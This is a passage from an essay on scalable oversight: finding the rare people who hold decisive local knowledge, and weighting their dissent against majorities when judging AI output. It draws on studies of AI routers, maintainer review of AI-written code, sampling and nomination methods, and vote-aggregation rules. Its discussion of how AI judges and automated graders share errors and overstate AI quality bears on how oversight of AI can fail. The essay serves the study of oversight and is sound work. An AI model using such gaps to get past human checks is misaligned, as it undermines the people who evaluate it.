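A router therefore helps only if it captures more of the opportunity than of the risk. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Some combinations did improve. On the cultural questions, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.2% when the router chose between Sonnet and unaided committees based on the consistency of each side's answers, but a perfect router would have reached 83.7%.

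The routers had poor information to work with. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For agreement within the human committee, the figure was 64%. One router that combined both sides' confidence always chose Gemini over people, so it missed all 418 available human corrections. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked, and this consistency led a router to reject 39 correct human refusals.

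Written rules did no better. Shi and colleagues told another AI to decide, from the question alone, whether to rely on a person or an AI. It used patterns from earlier research, including that people are better at judgements that depend on cultural context. On the cultural questions, this approach scored 6.9 points lower than relying on the AI every time.

These failures matter when knowledge is rare because an AI that lacks a fact often has no reason to doubt itself. If the gauge shows a healthy pressure, the AI will probably recommend Plan A every time, and a router that works by detecting hesitation would never send the plan to the two people who have worked at the station.

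### Maintainers who judge AI code

Maintainers of open-source software are well placed to judge changes to it, because they decide which changes to accept and may have looked after the same code for years. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, asked four maintainers to review AI-written changes to their own projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool.

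The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to address real problems reported by users. An automated grader had run tests on each of these changes, and most had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the changes they reviewed.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes, which shows how much such verdicts vary. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the automated grader's scores were 24 points higher than the maintainers'.

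The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. Only someone familiar with the project would notice some of these faults, such as a change that breaks a distant part of the code. Any good programmer who reads the change carefully should notice others. METR did not give the same changes to experienced programmers from outside the projects, so the study cannot separate the value of local knowledge from that of careful human review. METR staff reviewed changes in an earlier study, but it covered 18 tasks with much larger changes, so the results are hard to compare.

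The AI also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. A project's style rules are easy to give an AI once someone has written them down, but it would be harder to give it a maintainer's knowledge of why an odd piece of code exists or which parts the team plans to replace next month.

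The study gives only weak evidence about whether maintainers are becoming less necessary. Scores based on their verdicts rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, which would suggest a widening gap, but the estimate is imprecise. When METR counts only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so maintainers may find less to object to in the work of current models.

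### The withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one of its internal models, with solutions to or progress on 372 unsolved mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others relied on a related construction, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

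金融界 does not name the person or system that found the sign error. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, but an outside mathematician, a member of OpenAI's staff or another AI could have found it. The episode is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that human experts catch errors AI misses.

A sign error is a poor example of local knowledge, even if a mathematician found it, because everything needed to detect it is on the page or in published mathematics. The three withdrawals were also only 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, though one day is a short time to look for mistakes in that many.

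Experts who could find an error may decline to look for it. 金融界 reports that an association of professional mathematicians objected to the release, saying mathematicians had not asked for the work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao reposted the statement. A developer therefore has to identify the right experts and also give them a reason to help.

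### Knowing the answer or knowing when to doubt the AI

Anthropic's 2022 proposal for testing scalable oversight included an experiment in which people who could talk to an unreliable AI did better than both the AI alone and unaided people on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension. This might mean that ordinary people can question an AI and find its mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions. They think many participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. Participants sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing errors, participants might have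 sent more messages on the questions they got right.

The data fit this account but do not establish it. People probably ask more about problems they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if asking more helped. On the reading test, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, so a different explanation may apply there.

The strategy's benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and that the AI is right on a share a of those same questions. If the person answers what she knows and defers on the rest, she improves on the AI by

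k(1 − a).

If a person checking an AI's work knows 20% of the answers and the AI gets 60% of those right, her corrections can raise accuracy by 8 percentage points. If a better AI gets 95% of them right, the gain falls to 1 point. This is why Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage of human checking to shrink as models improve.

But a is the AI's accuracy on the questions that this person can answer, which may differ greatly from its overall accuracy. A more capable model will be better at general questions about pumps, yet it may still have no access to the fact that one gauge reads high. Suppose that 1% of maintenance plans depend on such facts, that an operator knows them and that the AI always gets those plans wrong. The operator then adds 1 percentage point of accuracy however good the AI becomes at the other 99%, and that small average gain may include catching a plan that would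 have broken the pump.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on questions where participants were unlikely to know the answer. In one, 192 people discussed questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with an AI that had answered 75% of them correctly when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its first answer. Their sense of what they knew was also a weak guide, since they were right only 60% of the time on questions where they had initially felt they were doing more than guessing.

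In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each checked an AI's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The AI was again right on 75%, and the freelancers were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether the AI had also suggested what to look up. Research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The experiment used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Still, with public information available, these generalists did not catch enough errors to do better than accepting every answer, and unpublished facts would be harder to check.

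### Building expert judgement into an automated judge

An AI can also catch up if someone extracts what the experts know and passes it on. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, tested on AI answers about the news. The researchers showed experts real AI answers and asked which clues they had noticed, what they had compared and what would have changed their minds. The technique comes from the same tradition as the interviews that uncovered nurses' cues for infection in newborn babies.

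The researchers turned recurring patterns in the interviews into written standards. Other experts then applied these standards to a set of examples, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The researchers then adjusted an automated judge until its labels matched the experts' labels about as well as the experts' labels matched each other, or until it stopped improving.

The standards for news source quality sort each source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag outlets under state control. Two experts who had not written the standards scored 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control on a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The automated judge was compared with the experts' settled labels on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and scored 0.81 out of 1 for source type and 0.97 for state control.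 It scored 0.86 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral.

Goldfarb and colleagues also gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a brief description and some unlabelled examples, and asked them to devise their own methods of judging sources. On identifying bad sources, the judge built with the experts' standards had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.30 for Codex's version and 0.03 for Claude Code's.

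The paper concludes that a capable model alone cannot recover expert standards, and that experts may be drawing on tacit distinctions. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its field, and the agents had to guess this definition. A capable person with the same brief instructions might also have guessed wrong. A better test would give the agents the written standards without the labelled examples or the later adjustments. If the agents then matched the experts, that would show that the knowledge they had lacked was explicit rather than tacit.

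The system also did much better at labelling individual sources than at judging whole answers. Its rankings of answers by overall source quality had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the two agents. The method still looks promising for general knowledge about sources, because a few experts could give several hundred hours of interviews and an automated judge could apply the results to millions of answers. Goldfarb and colleagues say that each new field needs its own experts and standards, which is expensive but possible for medicine or finance. Doing the same for every pumping station would be much less practical.

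### Knowledge that needs copying only once

The pumping station faces another obstacle besides cost. The nurses' cues stay useful because the signs of infection in newborns change little from year to year, and a rule about how pressure gauges tend to fail stays useful for the same reason. Once an AI has learned such a rule, the person who supplied it has no lasting advantage on that point, however many years she took to learn it.

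The fault in one gauge is different because someone may repair it. Suppose an operator tells the developer that the gauge reads high, and the developer adds this to the AI's records. If the crew replaces the gauge six months later and nobody updates the record, the AI will distrust an accurate reading and may order needless work, which makes the outdated record worse than having none.

The problem grows with the number of facts. If 5% of a site's recorded facts go out of date each month and nobody corrects them, only 0.95¹², or about 54%, will still be true after a year. The AI will not be able to identify the outdated ones. Keeping the records accurate requires people who keep reporting changes at the site or instruments that keep detecting them.

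Most expertise combines lasting rules with facts that go out of date. Goldfarb and colleagues' rule that a state-controlled outlet needs a warning could last for decades, but the list of outlets it covers can change in a week if a government takes over an independent newspaper. They plan to account for some of this change by refreshing about a third of their test questions as events develop. Similarly, a software maintainer's sense of good code may be worth copying once, but a copy of the team's plans for the next release needs constant updating.

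Better instruments could end some human advantages without making the AI more intelligent. A second pressure sensor connected to the AI would reveal the faulty gauge immediately. Cameras, repair logs and conversations with the crew could reveal other facts. An AI that works at a site for years might accumulate more local knowledge than any employee, particularly if staff come and go. People would then keep an advantage only where events leave no trace the AI can detect, or where someone has to suspect a problem before anyone thinks of installing a sensor.

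People could also lose their advantage through lack of practice. An operator learns how a pump behaves by making decisions about it and seeing the results. If an AI makes those decisions and the operator only approves them, she may get less of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. Her replacement may never acquire the knowledge. A developer who wants to consult people with this knowledge in ten years may have to leave some of the work to them now, even where the AI already does it slightly better.

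## Finding the few people who know

When 1% of a pool has the decisive knowledge, a random panel of three raters, the size Shi and colleagues used, has about a 3% chance of including someone who has it. The developer needs 230 raters to raise that chance to 90%. Even then, the people who know will almost certainly be outvoted, because a panel of 230 includes two or three of them on average and a majority requires 116.

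A bigger panel makes it likelier that a holder is present, but holders remain 1% of it. A better search raises the share itself:

| Share of holders among recruits | Panel of three includes a holder | Holders are a majority of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 15% | 39% | 6% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

Under majority voting, a search solves the problem only if most of the people it finds have the relevant knowledge. A much less precise search is enough if the aggregation rule can give weight to a lone dissenter. If 15% of the pool has the knowledge, a random panel of 14 will include at least one such person about 90% of the time.

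A developer can search by looking at people's credentials, asking them what they know, testing them, or asking other people to name them.

### Credentials

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that crowdsourcing works for simple labelling but fails when raters need knowledge of a field. The usual remedy is to recruit by qualification. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks for testing AI, used contributors with at least three years of practical experience, about 61% of them affiliated with leading Chinese research institutions and specialist universities. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which collected ratings of charts and other visualisations, required a bachelor's degree, at least 100 approved projects on the recruitment platform and an approval rate of at least 97%. These filters keep out careless raters, but requiring past projects would also exclude a pump operator who had the relevant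 knowledge and had never worked on the platform.

Among people who already know a subject, credentials may say little about who is right. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy did not clearly differ by title, age, employer or whether anyone had previously asked them for expert advice about the reef. Those who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence better matched how often they were right. Some of the groups had only five to eight members, so the study could have missed real differences. Credentials might also have mattered more if the study had included people who knew nothing about reefs.

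### Self-report

Asking people what they know allows the question to be as narrow as the case. For *RATE* (2026), a study of how to match scientific papers with reviewers, researchers emailed potential reviewers the titles and abstracts of up to six papers each. The reviewers rated their expertise on each paper using five described levels, from top expert to none. The researchers treated the 1,055 usable ratings as the truth when testing automatic matching, because they considered overlap between a reviewer's topics and a paper's a weak substitute for these ratings.

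A water company's developer could similarly ask, "Have you worked at this station in the past two years?" But when few people have the knowledge, false claims can outnumber true ones even if only a small share of the others make them. Suppose that 100 people in a pool of 10,000 have worked there, that 90% of them say so, and that 5% of the others also say so, out of carelessness or because specialists earn more. The developer gets 90 true claims and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the people who say yes have worked there. A follow-up question that only someone who had worked there could answer would help.

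A vaguer question, such as whether the rater knows anything relevant to the plan, would probably work less well, because an operator may not realise that the gauge matters until she sees how the plan uses it.

### Tests with known answers

In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that present research papers, raters had to answer seven out of ten background questions correctly before they could judge the videos about a paper. They rated their own familiarity with the paper's topic at 3.7 out of 5 on average. The researchers also had a language model answer background questions from general knowledge. A test that an AI can pass may confirm that raters know the basics, but it cannot identify people who know things the AI doesn't.

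It is also easy to write a test that measures nothing useful. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends giving a test to novices as well as experts. If both groups score the same, either the experts aren't experts or the test is poor, and nobody would notice without testing the novices. For the pumping station, a developer could take old work orders whose outcomes are on record and ask both crew members and equally qualified engineers from elsewhere which ones led to trouble. If the crew members don't do better, the test isn't measuring local knowledge.

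Some screening compares raters' answers with each other's instead of with known answers. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) hired eight professional recruiters, gave them a trial batch of queries and kept the four who agreed most often with the majority. This makes sense if people disagree mainly because some of them are careless. An operator who disagrees with the majority on one plan in fifty would pass this kind of screening. But if the trial batch were all plans for her own station, and most relied on the faulty gauge, she might look like the worst rater in the group.

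### Purposive and snowball sampling

Survey researchers have long had to find people whom a random sample would miss. In purposive sampling, the researcher chooses people for a characteristic that bears on the question, such as having signed a pumping station's maintenance log in the past five years. If the researcher chooses the wrong characteristic, the sample can miss people with relevant knowledge, such as a cleaner who hears the pump every night but doesn't sign the log.

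In snowball sampling, a researcher asks a few people to name others, asks those people to do the same, and continues until few new names appear. This can reach groups for which no list exists. But people with many acquaintances get named more often, a loner or someone who has quarrelled with the group may never be named, and the names tend to stay within the social circle where the researcher began. Because nobody knows how likely each person was to be included, the sample is a poor basis for estimating how common an opinion is.

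A developer who needs one fact about a gauge doesn't need a representative sample. The more serious risk is that people name colleagues who think as they do, so that ten nominations produce ten people with the same blind spot.

People may also name whoever has the highest status. *Expert Status and Performance* examined workshops in which experts said how well they expected one another to perform. These expectations correlated at about 0.5 with years of experience in the first three workshops, and at 0.68 to 0.85 with the experts' ratings of themselves. If peers mostly go by seniority and self-confidence, a developer might learn as much from a CV as from asking them. In the reef study, the 18 people whom other participants had recommended were not clearly more accurate than those who were recruited in other ways.

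### What neighbours know about each other's businesses

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested whether people who see each other constantly have knowledge worth collecting. They worked with 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, on the edge of the Indian city of Amravati, and put near neighbours into groups of about five. Behind a privacy screen, each owner ranked the group's members by how much a $100 grant would raise their profits. The researchers then gave the grant to a random third of the owners, so they could compare recipients with non-recipients whom neighbours had ranked similarly.

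The grant brought its winners an average return of 9.4% a month. For owners in the top third of the neighbours' rankings, the monthly return was between 24% and 30%. In the lower two thirds, the profits of owners who won the grant and those who didn't were statistically indistinguishable. Hussam and colleagues also found that each extra neighbour's report, up to the four they could test, improved the prediction. This suggests that many people each knew a little, and averaging works better in that case than when two people know everything that matters.

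How much the neighbours added to what an outsider could find out is less certain than the early accounts suggest. *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that owners in the top third on observable traits alone had monthly returns of 13.6%, compared with 38% when the researchers added the neighbours' rankings. But *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* (Masetto and Ubfal, 2023) corrects a coding error in that part of the analysis and finds that observable traits predicted returns better than the neighbours did. Its corrected estimates for household income imply monthly returns of about 40% for traits alone and 47% for traits and rankings together.

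The comparison still favours the traits somewhat, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same grant results they used to judge it, although their method limits overfitting. The neighbours, by contrast, made their predictions before anyone received money. Masetto and Ubfal confirmed the main finding that neighbours could identify owners with high returns. They also found that the rankings separated the best prospects from the middle group more clearly among men than among women.

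### When the answers affect who gets the money

Neighbours who know the truth may have reasons not to tell it. Hussam and colleagues told half of the groups that the person they ranked highest would receive extra tickets in the grant lottery. In those groups, the relationship between reality and the rankings of income, profits and assets was 30% to 34% weaker. Everyone had predicted the grant's effects before hearing about the extra tickets, so the experiment did not measure how much such an incentive would distort those predictions.

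The researchers tried two remedies. They paid some participants an average of 100 rupees, two thirds of a day's wage, under a scoring rule that rewards honest reports. They required others to show their rankings to the group. When lottery tickets were at stake and rankings were private, payment more than doubled the accuracy of people's reports about their neighbours. It also made people less likely to favour relatives and close friends. Showing rankings to the group improved accuracy when nothing was at stake but had no significant effect when tickets were. Neither remedy improved people's reports about themselves, which is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

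Participants were told only that honesty would earn them more on average, because the payment rule was too complicated to explain. Professional raters who worked under the same rule every week might learn to exploit it. But the method is cheap. J-PAL puts the cost of collecting the rankings and paying for honesty at about 40 rupees, or $0.70, per loan.

In a smaller test that comes closer to what a developer needs, Hussam and colleagues asked participants to name the group member who would give the most accurate reports. People chosen by a majority of their group were 40% more accurate than the others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The study therefore gives good evidence that neighbours know who will use a grant well, but only weak evidence that they know who is well informed.

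### Better information and a different idea of poverty

People with better local information can still look less accurate if they are answering a different question. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of choosing households for a small cash payment in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods. In about a third of them, officials recorded 49 indicators, such as roof type and whether the family had a motorbike, and a formula estimated each household's consumption. In another third, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by placing name cards along a string. The rest combined the two methods.

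The government counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. By that measure, the formula misclassified 30% of households and the residents misclassified about 33%. But the residents had information that the formula lacked. When people ranked their neighbours in a survey before the meetings, their rankings still correlated with actual consumption after the researchers had accounted for everything in the formula.

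But the residents also defined poverty differently. They considered a family's capacity to earn, and counted a widow's household as poorer than others with the same consumption. Their lists matched households' ratings of their own poverty more closely than the formula's lists did, and drew 60% fewer complaints. A developer who tested local people against the official measure would conclude that they were slightly worse judges, and might drop them, even though much of the gap seems to come from their different definition of poverty.

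Alatas and colleagues found no sign that local leaders steered the money to their relatives. This may differ from the favouritism in Amravati because the payment was only about $3 and the residents ranked one another in an open meeting. Tiredness may have done more harm than favouritism. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and residents were about six percentage points less likely to misclassify the first household they ranked than the last, although the evidence for that trend is weak. To avoid tiring them, a developer who finds two pump operators should probably not send them 500 plans in an afternoon.

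### Asking for the right quality

The wording of a nomination question matters too. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked up to 15 households in each of 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka who would be good at spreading news. They then told three or five people in each village about a raffle that anyone could enter with a free phone call, and counted the households that called. Villages averaged 8.1 calls when the researchers told randomly chosen people, 6.9 when they told respected elders, and 11.7 when they told the people villagers had named.

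The number of calls varied so much between villages that the difference between nominated and random people could have been chance (p = 0.19). The evidence is stronger when the researchers compare villages by whether they had told at least one nominee, including nominees they had picked at random. Villages where at least one nominee was told made 65% more calls than the others.

A second experiment, in 521 villages in the state of Haryana, used news about vaccination. The researchers recruited the six people whom villagers named most often and sent them regular reminders to pass on. Monthly clinics in these villages vaccinated an average of 23 children, compared with 18.1 where the researchers had chosen people at random. In other villages, they asked whom people trusted, or who was both trusted and good at spreading news. People chosen in these two ways brought in only 1.8 and 2.4 more children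 per clinic, respectively, than people chosen at random, differences too small to distinguish from zero.

Villagers often don't know who talks to whom, so it is surprising that they could identify the people who spread information well. Banerjee and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which they prove in a mathematical model. A person only needs to count how often news reaches her from each source, and over time the counts correctly rank people by how well they spread information.

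Something similar could happen in a maintenance crew, where everyone learns whose advice settles arguments about the pump. But the most influential person is not necessarily the one who noticed the gauge. Asking "Whom would you call if the pressure looked wrong?" is probably better than asking "Who is the best operator here?"

### Raters who have never met

All three field studies relied on people who had lived near each other for years. In Amravati, members of a group reported visiting each other 22 times in the previous month. Raters on an online platform are mostly strangers and have nothing to base a nomination on. A developer might be able to help them get to know each other. *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) reports early evidence that networking among entrepreneurs produces information about peers that may help direct support.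 Raters who discussed each other's work for several months might likewise learn who understands machinery. They still couldn't name an operator who had never joined the pool, so the developer would have to ask the water company's own staff who has the local knowledge.

Before anyone can ask that question, somebody has to suspect that the plan needs a specialist. A system can easily leave this possibility out. Shi and colleagues, for example, instructed their AI router to choose between an AI, which was the default, and people with internet access but no expertise. It could not have sent a maintenance plan to the crew.

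*MERIT* (2026), another system for assigning reviewers to papers, first lists the expertise needed to review each paper. Five people checked 405 items from the lists for 100 papers, and a majority approved 89.6% of the items. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what the lists leave out. If a list left out the operator's expertise, the operator would not see the plan. Still, an AI could list "someone who has recently used this station's instruments" without knowing about the faulty gauge, as long as it recognised that the plan depends on an instrument reading.

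Other systems try to learn from experience whom to ask. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that either answer a question or pass it to one of several experts. It shows that having several experts to choose from can make the model's own predictions much worse, because the model must also learn which expert to rely on. The paper's remedy is a training method that picks out a reliable expert from evidence of who is right.

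In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), an algorithm learned to send pictures to the more suitable experts in a group of three. Real people labelled the pictures, but the researchers created each expert's speciality by adding errors outside the categories that expert was supposed to know. The algorithm also had many pictures in each category to learn from. The gauge, by contrast, may matter to one decision a year, and the developer may never learn the outcome, so there would be little experience to learn from. Sometimes no single specialist knows enough to solve a task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) gives such tasks, undivided, to an expert whose narrow knowledge allows only a weak signal for evaluating the AI.

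At the pumping station, asking the crew whom they would call is probably cheaper than training a router. But the operator they name may gain from her answer, for example through paid overtime for checking the gauge. The payments that restored honesty in Amravati depended on comparing each person's report with those of several neighbours who also knew the business owner. At the station, only one other person knows about the gauge, and he may want the overtime too.

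## How much weight one dissenting judge should get

Finding the pump operator achieves little if her vote counts the same as everyone else's. The developer also needs a rule for how many opposing votes hers can outweigh. For yes-or-no questions, the best rule has been known for decades, but it assumes that judges make mistakes independently and that somebody knows how accurate each judge is.

### The log-odds rule

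Nitzan and Paroush derived the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, extended it to judges who influence each other or share information. Suppose that the two answers are equally likely in advance, that a judge is right with known probability a, and that the judges' errors are independent. The group is then most likely to be right if it gives each judge the weight

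w = ln(a / (1 − a))

and chooses the side with the larger total.

The weight of a judge's vote follows from Bayes' theorem. A judge who is right 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to vote for Plan B when it is the better plan as when it is the worse one, so her vote for it multiplies the odds in its favour by 19. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5. When votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add and can be used as weights. The first judge gets a weight of 2.94 and the second gets 0.41. Seven opponents who are each right 60% of the time have a total weight of 2.84 and eight have 3.24, so the first judge outweighs seven of them but not eight.

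A judge who only guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

Weak judges remain useful under this rule. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the best two. Log-odds weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%, because the best two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

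At the pumping station, though, the rule produces the same result as a majority vote. If the two operators are each right 95% of the time, their combined weight is 5.9. The 198 other raters, each right 60% of the time, have a combined weight of 80. To outweigh them, each operator would have to be wrong less than once in 10¹⁷ decisions.

A developer could use the same weights to train a reward model, counting each operator's comparison about 7.3 times as much as another rater's. The best-fitting reward gap in favour of Plan A would then fall from 4.6 to 2.6. The gap would reverse only if each operator's comparison counted more than 99 times as much.

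### When the majority shares an error

The total of 80 comes from counting the 198 raters as 198 separate pieces of evidence, but they all preferred Plan A because they trusted the same gauge. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing judges into blocs, so that errors are correlated within each bloc but independent between blocs. Each bloc then gets one weight, based on how often the bloc as a whole is right.

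Suppose that trusting a healthy gauge reading leads to the right plan 90% of the time. Because the 198 raters all rely on that reading, they have a total weight of ln 9, or 2.2, as would 10,000 raters. The two operators also form a bloc, since they both rely on their memory of the same repair, so they get 2.94 between them instead of 5.9. Plan B is narrowly favored, with about a 68% chance of being right. The developer could identify the blocs by asking raters what they relied on, which is easier than asking them to prove they are right.

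When errors are only partly shared, a common measure of how much evidence n judges provide is the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0.2, the 198 raters are worth about 4.9 independent ones, and no number of extra raters can raise the figure above five. Five independent raters at 60% have a combined weight of about two, less than that of one operator. This comparison is rough, because the effective sample size measures how much averaging reduces random variation and does not predict how often a vote will be right.

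Most of the recent measurements come from AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and found that the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate models made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

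A unanimous panel can be much less reliable than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators on such questions are worth between four and six independent ones, which would make people more independent than AI models. But the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made was scored as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the kind of shared error that matters at the pumping station.

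Recruiting judges from different backgrounds might seem an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit can be small. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two judges who each accept 40% of false claims will both accept a given false claim 16% of the time if their errors are independent, and 28% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The figure falls below 16% only if the judges tend to err on different claims. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing AI models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

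### Estimating accuracy from a short record

The 95% figure for the operator was invented. A real developer would have to estimate it, and a short record is a dangerous basis for log-odds weights. Someone who has been right about all three plans she has judged has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives her infinite weight and lets her overrule everybody.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses a more cautious rule, which sets each judge's weight at their estimated accuracy minus one half. An operator with a 95% record then outweighs four raters with 60% records but not five, and an operator with a perfect record would only tie with five. Berend and Kontorovich point out that this rule cannot exploit a single very competent expert as log-odds weights can.

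A Bayesian approach avoids infinite weights without imposing such a low ceiling. If every level of accuracy is equally plausible before the developer sees any record, a judge's weight becomes

ln((number right + 1) / (number wrong + 1)).

An operator who has been right three times out of three gets a weight of 1.39, enough to outweigh three opponents who are each right 60% of the time. She would need 18 correct answers in a row to reach a weight of 2.94. If her special knowledge matters to one decision a year, that would take at least 18 years, and she would probably retire before then.

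### Learning reliability from agreement

Developers often have no known answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. They had medical records in mind, where several people may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows the truth. Their method works as follows:

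1. Make a provisional estimate of the right answer to each question, for example from the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat these estimates as the truth, and calculate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is right.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the formulas. In step 3, the probability that k is the right answer to a question is proportional to

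π_k × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × … × θ_M(k),

where π_k is how common answer k is overall and θ_m(k) is the probability that rater m would vote as they did if k were right. Step 2 updates π and θ from the current probabilities. For two equally common answers and raters who err equally often in both directions, step 3 is the log-odds rule with estimated accuracies.

Dawid and Skene's method works well when raters differ mainly in skill or care. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators. Two were adversarial, but the annotators had no blind spot in common. With three annotators per item, majority voting was right on 81.2% of items and Dawid and Skene's method on 88.2%. With seven, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%.

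Suppose an operator and four generalists each judge ten maintenance plans. All five correctly judge the same six plans, three sound and three unsound. The other four plans rely on the faulty gauge, and the generalists accept them while the operator rejects them. The operator is right on all ten, and each generalist is right on six.

If the method starts from the majority's answers, step 2 gives each generalist an accuracy of 100% and the operator 60%, the reverse of the truth. Step 3 then gives the generalists' votes more weight and hers less, so the four wrong answers look more certain, and repeating the steps doesn't correct them. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which makes one person making four mistakes much more likely than four people making the same four mistakes by coincidence.

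Torrance (1994), in a thesis on evaluating medical tests without a perfect reference test, describes the same distortion. When some observers' errors depend on each other, the method usually overestimates those observers' accuracy and underestimates the accuracy of any independent observers. With Kohli's AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method was right slightly less often than majority voting on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more often on another.

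Checking judges for contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to two judges separately. If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. But generalists who wrongly accept "the gauge is accurate" and reject "the gauge reads high" are consistent, so this check would not catch their mistake. Testing the judges on a few plans with known outcomes would be more useful, provided some of those plans depend on the gauge.

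### Cooke's test questions

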